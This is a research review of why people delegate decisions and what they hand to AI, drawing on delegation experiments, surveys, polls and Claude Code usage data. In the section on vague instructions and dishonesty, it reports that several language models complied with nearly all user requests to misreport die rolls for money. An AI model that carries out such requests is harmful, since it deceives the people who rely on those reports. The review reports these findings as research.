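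People can also avoid a choice without delegating it. *The psychology of doing nothing* (Anderson, 2003) reviews several ways they do this, including putting the choice off and sticking with the status quo. It lists anticipated regret and the difficulty of the choice as two of the causes. The traveller could leave six hotel pages open for a week and find that all the rooms have gone. If she delegates, she avoids the choice and still gets a room. Steffel and Williams found that people facing a difficult choice were less likely to opt out of it altogether when they could delegate it.

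This may matter most where not choosing is expensive. Misuraca and colleagues describe an analysis of 800,000 employees whose workplace retirement plans offered between 2 and 59 funds. Plans with fewer than 10 funds had the highest participation rate, and the plans with 59 had the lowest. Employers who offer many funds could differ in other ways, so the number of funds may not be the cause. But an employee who never chooses a fund may lose far more than one who lets someone else pick an adequate one.

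### Choosing for others and escaping blame

If the traveller books a bad room for herself, she answers only to herself, but her parents may blame her if she books one for them. In 2016, Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham compared choices people made for themselves with choices they made for others, including business decisions, hotels and restaurant meals. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* reports that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else.

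The three researchers concluded that people wanted to avoid feeling responsible or being blamed. Concern about others did not make people more likely to delay the decision or flip a coin, although either would also have spared them from choosing. Participants delegated only to people who could take responsibility, even if those people had no expertise. If the same is true of software, an assistant that chooses the parents' hotel will relieve the traveller of the decision only if she and her parents would hold the assistant responsible for it.

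Economists have measured blame in experimental games by letting players fine each other. When one player delegates an unpopular decision, much of the punishment moves to the player who makes it, and people delegate partly for this reason. Delegation may also leave the people affected by the decision worse off. In *Self-interest Through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had participants either decide how much money to share with another person or hire agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants who hired agents could benefit from a selfish decision without making it themselves.

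People have a reason to make a decision themselves when they expect praise for it. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving credit*, found that people received larger rewards for a fair decision when they made it themselves than when a delegate made it. Someone who expects her sister to love a gift has a reason to choose it herself. If she expects an argument over dinner seating, she has a reason to let her cousin draw up the plan.

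The wish to escape an awkward decision is often weak, though. Hausfeld, Fischbacher and Knoch (2020), in *The value of decision-making power in social decisions*, asked how much people would pay to get rid of one. A decision-maker had to divide 200 points among herself and three other players. She could give everyone 50 points, or take 90 for herself, give 90 to a second player and leave the other two with 10 each. She could also pass the decision to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. By delegating, she might get the extra 40 points without taking them from anyone herself.

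Each decision-maker chose nine times whether to keep the decision or delegate it, with a bonus or a penalty of up to 20 points for delegating. More than 85% never gave up points to delegate. About half gave up at least one point to keep the decision, and 7% kept it even when delegating would have earned them 20 points. Those who switched between the fair and the unfair split kept the decision less often than those who always picked the same one. Consistently fair and consistently selfish people did not differ significantly in how often they kept it.

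So people tend to give up a decision more easily when they have no firm preference. This may help explain why more people were willing to pay to delegate in the lottery experiment, where Freundt and colleagues deliberately made the two options equally attractive. Price probably matters too. In the experiments with earphones and jelly beans, somebody offered to take the choice away for free. Many people will accept such an offer, but far fewer would pay for it.

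### Painful decisions and medical care

Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents facing the withdrawal of their infant's treatment, a decision with no good option. Steffel and Williams cite this study, among others, as evidence that people often prefer to choose for themselves even when choosing is hard on them. For example, a parent can suffer from having made the decision and still not wish that a doctor had made it.

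An offer to take over such a decision may also fail to spare the parent. Beattie and colleagues define decision aversion as a preference for receiving an outcome without being asked. But once a doctor says "Would you like me to decide?", the parent has to answer, and may feel responsible for the answer. Steffel and Williams considered whether people who delegate feel doubly responsible, for the outcome and for having passed the decision on. They found the opposite when people were choosing ice cream, but that result is a poor guide to decisions about a child's life.

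Steffel and Williams cite two studies from the late 1990s in which patients who were afraid of making the wrong decision were more likely to want their doctor to choose the treatment. These studies show only a correlation, and severe illness might explain it by making patients both more afraid and more inclined to rely on a doctor. The surgery experiment provides evidence of cause, but its participants were healthy students imagining a neck injury.

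In that experiment, the plain version had an eighth-grade reading level, the highest that international standards for patient decision aids recommend. The jargon version had a 13th-grade level, which is typical of real health materials. If wording alone can nearly double the share of people who want the doctor to decide, how many patients prefer this may partly depend on how hospitals write their leaflets.

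Patients who want information do not necessarily want to decide. One patient may want to hear about every risk and then have the surgeon choose, while another may want the final say without the statistics. A short memory test in the surgery experiment helps to separate the two wishes. Among students who had taken in the facts well enough to answer every question about the scenario correctly, 38% of those who read the jargon version still left the choice to the doctor, compared with 14% of those who read the plain-language version.

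After reading the version with jargon, 41% of students passed the test, compared with 72% for the other version. Steffel and Williams suspect that students paid less attention to the difficult text because they could delegate. Nearly everyone had understood both versions in an earlier check, where the questions were on the same page as the scenario. But students in the main experiment had to answer from memory, and jargon may be harder to remember.

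People who leave major decisions to others may still care about small ones. Misuraca and colleagues describe a study of nursing-home patients who could choose things like when to watch a film and how to arrange their bedroom furniture. Having these choices improved their psychological and physical well-being. A patient could reasonably want her surgeon to choose the operation but object strongly if a nurse moved her armchair. An observer therefore can't tell who wants to make a decision from how important it is, and the conditions in the table below are more useful clues.

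| | People are more likely to keep the choice when | People are more likely to give it away when |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | They know what they want | They have no firm preference |
| Options | One is clearly better | The options are similar, or each means giving something up |
| Consequences for the chooser | They expect credit for a good decision | They expect regret or blame for a bad one |
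| People affected | The choice is for themselves | The choice is for someone else and the options are unappealing |
| Delegate | Nobody else can take responsibility | Someone can take responsibility, especially an expert |
| Price of delegating | They have to pay to be rid of the choice | Someone offers to take it for nothing |

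## Which decisions do people say they would hand to AI?

The delegation experiments covered only a few kinds of decision, and in most of them the delegate was another person. Surveys about AI can cover many more kinds, because respondents only have to imagine handing over their schedule, diet or savings. But survey evidence is weaker, because respondents' answers have no consequences for them.

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about everyday tasks between April and July 2026. All of them had used AI before. Each person rated nine tasks, one picked at random from each of nine areas of life, which produced 2,601 ratings of 45 tasks. Respondents imagined that an AI system could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want automated, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

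| Area of life | Average automation preference | Some of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking a trip, tracking a lost bag |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, translating, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Making flashcards, practising a language |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, planning minor repairs |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Managing subscriptions, tracking a budget |
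| Workplace | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims, reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Reviewing symptoms, planning workouts |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, editing videos |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress |

An average of 2.40 is between "a moderate amount" and "a lot", and 1.51 is halfway between "a little" and "a moderate amount". Mental health is an outlier, and the averages for the other eight areas are within half a point of each other. Answers varied more between people than between areas. In personal finance, for example, 18.7% of respondents wanted the AI to do none of the task and 17.0% wanted it to do everything.

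The high average for travel covers five tasks, and only one was booking, so it doesn't show that people want AI to book trips. The others were tracking a lost bag, writing a packing list, planning a commute and finding a restaurant, all of which an AI can do without spending money. On average, fewer than 60 people rated each task, which Wheeler and colleagues consider too few for reliable comparisons between single tasks.

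The averages probably overstate how much automation the general public wants. Wheeler and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Just over half the respondents were under 35, 62% had a positive view of AI, and 54% used language models at least once a day. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that only 27% of American adults use AI every day, based on a university survey of 5,154 people from the same summer.

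### Trust, savings and fulfilment

Wheeler and colleagues also found that trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation, holding the area of life and many other factors constant. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation, so someone who trusted an AI completely with a task would want about 1.9 points more than someone who did not trust it at all.

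People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to take the lead (0.20 for each point), had already used AI for the task (0.16), or expected to save money (0.07 for each point). Those who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less, with a difference of about 0.3 points between the least and the most worried.

These are associations, and some are almost true by definition, since a person who wants an AI to lead a task will also want it to do more of the task. Earlier use might make people comfortable with automation, but people who already liked automation may also have been the first to try it.

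Privacy concern did not predict automation preference once the model included trust and the other factors. It averaged 3.32 out of 5 for both mental health and personal finance, but 2.34 for learning. People may still care about privacy when they delegate, because their answers about trust may already reflect that concern. For example, someone who fears that an AI will leak her bank details will probably say she doesn't trust it with her money.

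Relevance to identity did not predict automation preference either, but the survey was a weak test of this because its question was about how much the *results* of a task affect a person's "long-term well-being or identity". The traveller might want to write the message to her family herself because writing it matters to her, even if the message will have no lasting effect on her life. The question about fulfilment comes closer to measuring this kind of attachment, and people did want less automation for tasks they found more fulfilling.

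After these adjustments, respondents' general attitude to AI also had no clear association with their preference for automation. Knowing that someone likes AI therefore helps little in predicting this preference if we already know how much they trust AI with the task.

Respondents also said what they would pay for an automated version of each task. The median was $10 as a one-off payment or $5 a month, and 28.8% of the one-off answers were zero. People did not offer the most money in the areas where they wanted the most automation. The median one-off payment was $5 for travel but $15 for workplace tasks. People may sometimes want an AI to do most of a task only because they find the task a nuisance and the help is free.

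### Keeping the final say

Respondents who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included requests for help such as suggestions or explanations, and 48.0% included requests for the AI to do the task or take an action itself. About a quarter included both. Wheeler and colleagues describe a recurring wish for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work by itself while the person keeps authority over steps with serious consequences. For example, one respondent wanted an AI to adjust health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

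What people asked of the AI depended on the task. They asked it to act in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments and 70.4% of answers about translation. In 91.9% of answers about support during emotional distress, they asked for help or collaboration.

However, only 8.8% of all answers explicitly said that the person should keep approval, choice or an override. This is weak evidence that people generally want bounded autonomy. Respondents were asked how the AI should perform the task, not who should decide, so many may have assumed they would have the final say. Others may have been happy to do without it. People who wanted no automation never saw the question, and they might have had the most to say about control.

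Far more people say they want AI to ask before acting when a survey raises the matter directly. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, runs an international survey series called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that the series reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. More than a thousand people took part in the sixth round, which dealt with AI agents. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. These settings included handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics.

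The 8.8% and the eight in ten are compatible because few people think to demand approval when they describe how an AI should schedule a dentist's appointment, but most choose it when a survey offers it as a safeguard for money or health. The second question also mentions delay as the only drawback of being asked, though a traveller who would welcome one question about a payment might not welcome twenty.

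People seem to keep this preference after thinking it over. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, where they read briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Technology companies collaborated on the forum, but academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing material for balance. Meta, one of those companies, reports in its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) that participants wanted agents to adapt to their culture, but preferred to tell the agent about it themselves instead of letting it guess from their location or language.

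### Tasks at work

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers almost the same question that Wheeler and colleagues asked, and had them rate tasks from their own occupations. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Before answering, workers considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their jobs.

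Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of tasks, giving them an average rating above 3, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. Only 7.1% averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. Workplace tasks in the 2026 survey had a similar average of 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 4, which equals 2.96 on this one.

When workers at least moderately favoured automating a task, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69.4% of responses). Nearly half said the task was repetitive, and about a quarter said it was stressful. Workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and of tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks got a positive rating. Several workers there welcomed help with organising their work but wanted to do the creative part themselves.

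Shao and colleagues also asked about human involvement, using a five-level Human Agency Scale:

- **H1:** The AI handles the task entirely by itself.
- **H2:** The AI needs minimal human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** The person and the AI are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** The AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

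In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 most often. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and the same level for 26.9%. For 16.4% of tasks, workers chose a level two above the experts' choice, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*.

Shao and colleagues interpret the gap as a desire for more control than the technology requires. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively, and all five levels describe what the AI can do or needs. A worker could choose H4 because she wants to stay involved or because she thinks the AI would do the task badly without her. Comments that workers recorded at the start of the survey somewhat support the second reading. When they described how they might use AI at work,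 28% expressed worries or negative feelings. Of these, 45% doubted AI's accuracy or reliability, while 16% missed human qualities in it, a category that included concerns about creative control and keeping a say in decisions.

This ambiguity matters more as AI improves. A more capable system might change the minds of workers who chose H4 because they doubted the AI of early 2025, but it would make little difference to those who chose it because they like making the decisions. Later research has kept the same wording. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) uses it to compare the views of workers and software developers, and *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026) adapts the scale to 12 student tasks.

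Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, added a measure of how pointless a task feels, based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". They asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks, including whether anything important would change if they stopped doing the task and whether they did it only for appearances. When the pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between ratings), the wish for automation was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale. Workers also thought that pointless tasks needed less human involvement.

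The tasks that felt least pointless often involved making decisions, such as planning a fundraising event, while those that felt most pointless were routine, such as processing loan applications. This resembles the division between planning decisions, which workers keep, and execution decisions, which they hand over. But a task that feels pointless to the worker can still matter a great deal to someone else, such as a loan applicant.

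### Doctors, teachers and companions

In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries about giving AI whole roles. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion, followed by mental-health advisor, teacher for their children and doctor. According to Neuroscience News, three-quarters would use an AI companion and 45% would accept an AI doctor.

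The companion figure is less surprising given that respondents were agreeing with a statement about using an AI companion for support with "day-to-day tasks". Someone who wanted help with their calendar could agree without wanting an artificial friend. The mental-health statement was about using a chatbot to talk through a "minor" problem.

The two more popular statements begin "I would use", while the two less popular ones begin "I would let", as in "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". People can talk something through with a chatbot and still make every decision themselves, but they give an AI more authority when they let it diagnose them or handle a child's schooling. The ranking may therefore reflect how much authority each statement gives the AI, as well as how people feel about each role.

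The answers also date from July and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the percentages are a poor guide to current opinion. The differences between countries may last longer. Willingness still varied between countries by nearly 30 percentage points after Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for personal characteristics such as anxiety, optimism and trust in online information. An assistant with the same default settings everywhere would probably suit some countries much better than others.

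### How the question changes the answer

Polls of the general public in late 2026 found much more reluctance to delegate than the surveys about tasks did. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports a poll in which the market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults in October what they would let a personal AI agent do without checking first. Conjointly asked 1,385 Americans the same questions. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) covers a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention services and so has an interest in public worry about fraud. The Rutgers survey recruited people online to match the population on characteristics such as age and region, then weighted the answers, but its sample was not random.

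| What the question was about | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a *task* AI should do (Wheeler and colleagues) | 289 US adults who had used AI | About 90% wanted it to do at least a little of a travel task |
| What AI may do *without checking first* (Laguilles) | 1,442 Australian adults | 8% would let it book flights or holidays |
| Using a credit card for a *purchase the person had requested* (Bacudo) | 2,026 US adults | 50% were uncomfortable |
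| Making the final *decision* about someone's job, loan, college place, parole or priority for treatment (Rutgers) | 5,154 US adults | Fewer than 10% would allow it without human supervision |

The traveller could easily be among the 90% and still not let an AI book her flight without checking with her first. She can hand over a "task" and keep the final approval, but she gives up that approval if the AI acts "without checking first". The two surveys also asked different people in different countries about different things, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

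The Rutgers survey allows a cleaner comparison because the same people considered both possibilities. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final decision, and fewer than 10% would let it make that decision unsupervised. Around half wanted no AI at all in the five kinds of decision.

However, these decisions belong to employers, banks and parole boards, so respondents would not be delegating them. They can only imagine being judged by an AI or seeing others judged by one. Their answers reflect who they think should be allowed to judge people, and do not reliably show whether they want to choose their own hotels. The answers do help explain why a loan officer might gladly hand over the processing of applications while most of the public would object to an AI approving them.

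In the Conjointly poll, half the Australians and 40% of the Americans would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking with them first. Only 25% of Australians would allow even the most popular activity, adding items to a shopping list. An unwanted item is easy to delete from a list, so many of those who refused were probably rejecting agents altogether instead of judging each activity. About half of Australians (51%) would not consider using a personal AI agent at all.

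The answers still show which activities the more willing half would delegate. Negotiating a lower bill (19%), managing a calendar (17%) and making a restaurant reservation (17%) were well ahead of booking travel (8%) and making a purchase (7%). Reluctance to let AI spend money seems to explain this gap better than difficulty does, since negotiating a bill is harder than buying something.

In the SEON question, the person has already asked for the purchase, so almost no choice remains. The half who felt uncomfortable may have feared fraud or a mistake with their card details, and may not have wanted to decide anything further. An assistant could misread this discomfort as a wish to choose the product and offer more options when the person only wanted a safer way to pay.

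The word "agent" is also ambiguous. SEON found that 68% of Americans used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, but only 32% of the Americans in the Conjointly poll would consider using a personal AI agent. The most likely explanation is that many people in the SEON survey counted ordinary chatbots as agents.

### Where the surveys agree and disagree

The surveys agree most about spending. Personal finance ranked in the middle of the nine areas that Wheeler and colleagues studied. This doesn't necessarily contradict the polls, because the finance tasks involved analysing statements, collecting account information, managing subscriptions, budgeting and monitoring credit. People will apparently let an AI do a fair amount of work on their finances as long as it doesn't spend their money.

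Trust also matters in several surveys, although each measured a different kind. Wheeler and colleagues found that trust in the AI for the particular task was the strongest predictor, and the workers' most common worry was accuracy. In the 35-country study, the strongest predictor was trust in online information in general. Enjoyment and meaning have a smaller influence, which appears in the surveys of workers and in the answers about everyday life.

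Survey results on mental health differ widely. It had the lowest automation preference of the nine everyday areas, but in the 35-country study people accepted an AI mental-health advisor more readily than an AI doctor. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. People can talk to a chatbot about a bad week, but it makes little sense to ask how much of their journaling or reflection on their own mood an AI should do for them.

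Older people were more reluctant in both polls that reported age. Among Australians, 12% of those over 55 would consider using a personal agent, compared with 38% of those under 30. But in the SEON survey, 47% of Generation Z were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 34% of Millennials. Women were less willing than men to give AI any of the four roles in the 35-country study, but in the Conjointly poll the gap was only four percentage points.

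People's views also depend on whom they compare the AI with. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents trusted a human worker more than an AI agent to do the tasks (3.41 against 3.02 out of 5), and trusted a team of both about as much as the human. But in the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, 38% of participants in the sixth round and 36.6% in the ninth agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Sixth-round participants ranked elected representatives among the least trusted groups, so their answers may reflect their opinion of politicians more than their opinion of AI.

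## What do people do when an AI can decide for them?

People's survey answers may not match what they do when the decision is real. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether they used the advice. Better evidence comes from experiments in which delegating has real consequences and records of software that already makes decisions for its users.

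### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2018, they reported that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. A slight change can't improve accuracy much, so part of the attraction was probably having some control over the decision. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite pattern in participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. These participants preferred its judgment to a person's, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation.

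The type of task explains some of this conflict. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that aversion is stronger for subjective tasks, which depend on taste or emotion, than for objective ones such as predicting share prices. The traveller might trust software to predict which flight will be late, but not to judge which gift her sister will love. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews experiments with real incentives and treats aversion and appreciation as responses to circumstances, so the same person can show both. What people know about the algorithm also matters. Schaap and Bosse note that some earlier studies gave participants too little information about its expertise or accuracy, which favoured the human.

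### Reluctance to give up authority

Someone who won't let an algorithm decide may dislike algorithms, or may dislike letting anyone else decide. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments designed to separate these motives, one on hiring and one on forecasting, both with real incentives. The experiments measured how willing each participant was to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. People who object only to algorithms should underuse only the AI, while people who object to losing authority should underuse both agents.

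Participants underused both the AI and the human agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better. Distrust of machines does not easily explain this, because participants were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that much apparent algorithm aversion may be a general preference for making one's own decisions. This agrees with the delegation game of Ferreira and colleagues, in which people valued control even when the alternative was a computer program rather than another person. If Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf are right, better evidence of an AI's accuracy will not fully persuade users who want to decide for themselves.

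An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024), measured this reluctance in money. Participants made a series of choices in which the payment for ceding control to an algorithm varied. The point at which they switched showed how much they would give up to avoid the algorithm, or to use it. Information about the algorithm's performance made participants more willing to rely on it, even when ceding control cost them extra, but they still used it too little.

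Overconfidence may account for some of the remaining reluctance. Irlenbusch describes a study by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers often chose not to delegate hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own ability to recruit. They delegated more after feedback on their own errors, but explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants did not increase acceptance. People can believe that an AI is better than most people and still think they are better than the AI. But overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Owens and colleagues found a control premium even after accounting for participants' beliefs about their own ability.

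Irlenbusch also discusses accountability. Allen and Choudhury found that experienced workers resisted algorithmic advice more than others did because they felt answerable for what happened if they accepted bad advice. This is a sensible reason to make a decision oneself at work, where someone can lose her job over a mistake, but it probably matters less in a laboratory experiment.

People also care what the algorithm is designed to do. TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, a project summary from a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment with lotteries. Most participants were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the expected payout. Clearly fewer delegated to one that used their previous choices to predict what they would choose themselves. After a lottery paid nothing, participants were more likely to abandon the second algorithm, but not the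 first. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason for the difference. This is awkward for the makers of personal assistants, who want their products to learn each user's tastes. The traveller may be more willing to let her assistant find the cheapest fare than to let it guess which hotel she would like.

### Trading the final say for a better result

Schaap and Bosse report three experiments on how much people care about having the final say when a human or an algorithm chooses for them. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples in the paper add up to 631. Each participant compared a human expert with an algorithm and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Some of these agents recommended a choice and waited for approval, while others decided and carried out the decision automatically. The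 agents also differed in how good their promised results were.

In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. The second used the same returns but gave each participant £1 of real money. In the third, people imagined using a dating service that picked a match with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each feature explained.

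| Experiment | Better results from the algorithm | Better results from the human | Final say with the algorithm | Final say with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 25.5% | 20.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 24.8% | 21.4% | 0.5% (not significant) | 0.0% (not significant) |
| Imagined date | 10.1% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 13.3% |

When people imagined investing, a higher return from the algorithm raised its average rating by 2.4 points, while having the final say over it added only half a point. With real money, the final say made no detectable difference. For dates, the final say raised the algorithm's rating by 1.7 points and greater accuracy by 1.3. Participants showed no general preference for the human in the investment experiments and only a slight one for dates.

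These results don't show that people care about control in love but not in money. A return of 21% is so much better than 3% that it could outweigh almost anything else, and people choosing between 4% and 5% might care more about the final say. In the experiment with real money, having the final say only meant choosing between a "buy" button and an "abort" button for a single £1 investment. The dates were imaginary, so we don't know whether people would insist on a say over real ones. Still, the difference makes sense because everyone agrees that more profit is better, while only the person on the date can say whether the match is good.

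The investment results may also help explain why people seem so cautious in polls. The Conjointly survey, for example, asked people to give up the final say but offered them nothing in return. Some people who refuse on those terms would presumably agree if they got a much better result.

Others keep control even when delegating could leave them better off. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares three kinds of AI help in negotiations: an adviser, a coach and a delegate that acts for the user. People who preferred the adviser valued staying "in control", although a delegate required less effort and could bring larger gains. Those who preferred the delegate liked having less to think about. The paper interprets the first group's choice as a control premium, but this explanation was developed after the results were known, and the paper calls the findings suggestive.

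### Passing on a moral choice

People often say that machines should not make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people held this view in scenarios about driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the machine's decision turned out well. But people may judge a machine differently when they have to make the decision themselves. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this with real donations to charity.

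In Hüholt and Szech's experiment, each participant chose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default, so participants had to act to help the larger group. Before choosing, they could pass the decision on, some to an AI and others to another participant, knowing that they would then not learn the outcome. The researchers carried out one decision in ten.

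In two experiments, most people chose a charity themselves instead of delegating the choice, but those offered an AI delegated more often than those offered another person. In the first experiment, with 800 participants, mostly students, the rates were 17% for the AI and 6.75% for the person. In the second, with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, they were 27.8% and 18.3%.

The second experiment also tested whether people delegated to escape responsibility. For half the participants, the donation was hypothetical. When it was real, more people delegated to the AI (29.7%, against 25.9% when hypothetical), but fewer delegated to a person (15.9%, against 20.7%). People who delegated felt less responsible than those who did not, especially when the delegate was an AI. Earlier research had found that people pass unpleasant choices only to someone who can take responsibility.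 People who delegate to an AI seem to believe it can take responsibility too.

Participants also rated how well AI can make decisions like this one, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.81 among those who could delegate a real decision to an AI, 2.63 among those who could delegate a hypothetical one to an AI, and 2.47 among those who could delegate only to a person, whether or not the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech assigned people to these groups at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI. They conclude that people raised their opinion of the AI to justify giving it the decision.

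This effect is small, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. The hypothetical version also removed the effort of choosing as well as the responsibility, because participants knew they would never have to name a charity. But effort alone can't explain why delegation to a person moved in the opposite direction. The reasons people gave in the first experiment also fit the idea of a convenient belief. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, though Hüholt and Szech had told them nothing about its quality. Only 4% of those who delegated to a person gave this reason, while 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to the AI.

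Other people may accept an AI as an excuse, but they may also give less credit for using one. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people treated delegators more leniently after a bad result if a machine had failed, but not if a human had. Hüholt and Szech cite an older experiment in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a human.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

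Delegation can also let people benefit from dishonesty without spelling it out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report ten die rolls that they had observed in private. A reported one earned one cent, a two earned two cents, and so on. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

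- **Rules:** About 75% were honest when they had to say exactly which number the machine should report for each roll.
- **Examples:** About 50% were honest when they picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine.
- **Goals:** About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A participant could turn the dial towards profit without telling the machine to lie. The 15% figure relies on a strict definition of honesty, which counted anyone who set the dial even one notch short of full accuracy as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

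In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to do so when vague instructions let them be dishonest without asking for it outright, but about half delegated whichever method of instruction they had. Being able to give vague instructions seems to have changed what people asked for, but not how often they delegated. Dishonesty is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason people delegated.

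Most people now instruct assistants in ordinary language. When 390 participants did so, they described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, similar to the result for explicit rules. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. When asked to cheat fully, about half the human agents refused, even though complying earned them money. In the same series of experiments, Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Explicitly forbidding false reports at the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current assistants may behave differently.

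The effect of delegation on selfishness is less consistent. In a dictator game, one player divides money with another who has no say. Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* found that people who handed this decision to ChatGPT acted more in their own interest and felt less moral discomfort. But RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reports that delegating to an AI made people more generous in the dictator game, though less cooperative in three other games. In all four games, participants were more likely to delegate again if delegation had earned them more money.

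People do not always want to keep delegating after trying it. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarizes the die-roll and related experiments, which involved more than 8,000 people. It reports that many participants wanted to go back to doing the tasks themselves afterwards.

Delegating can also damage a relationship. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a game in which lenders were more willing to delegate a lending decision to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm. The borrowers explained that the lender had shown little effort or involvement. The traveller's family might react similarly if they learned that an assistant had written her message to them.

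### Who decides in Claude Code

Usage records show what people delegate in their own work. The largest set in this report comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's analysis, described earlier, covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Many people say in surveys that they want a similar arrangement, in which the AI does much of the work and the person decides what the work is for.

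Claude did more between instructions when it made more of the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. It also did more for people who knew the subject well. An instruction from a novice typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts can presumably hand over more at once because they can say precisely what they want and recognise a bad result.

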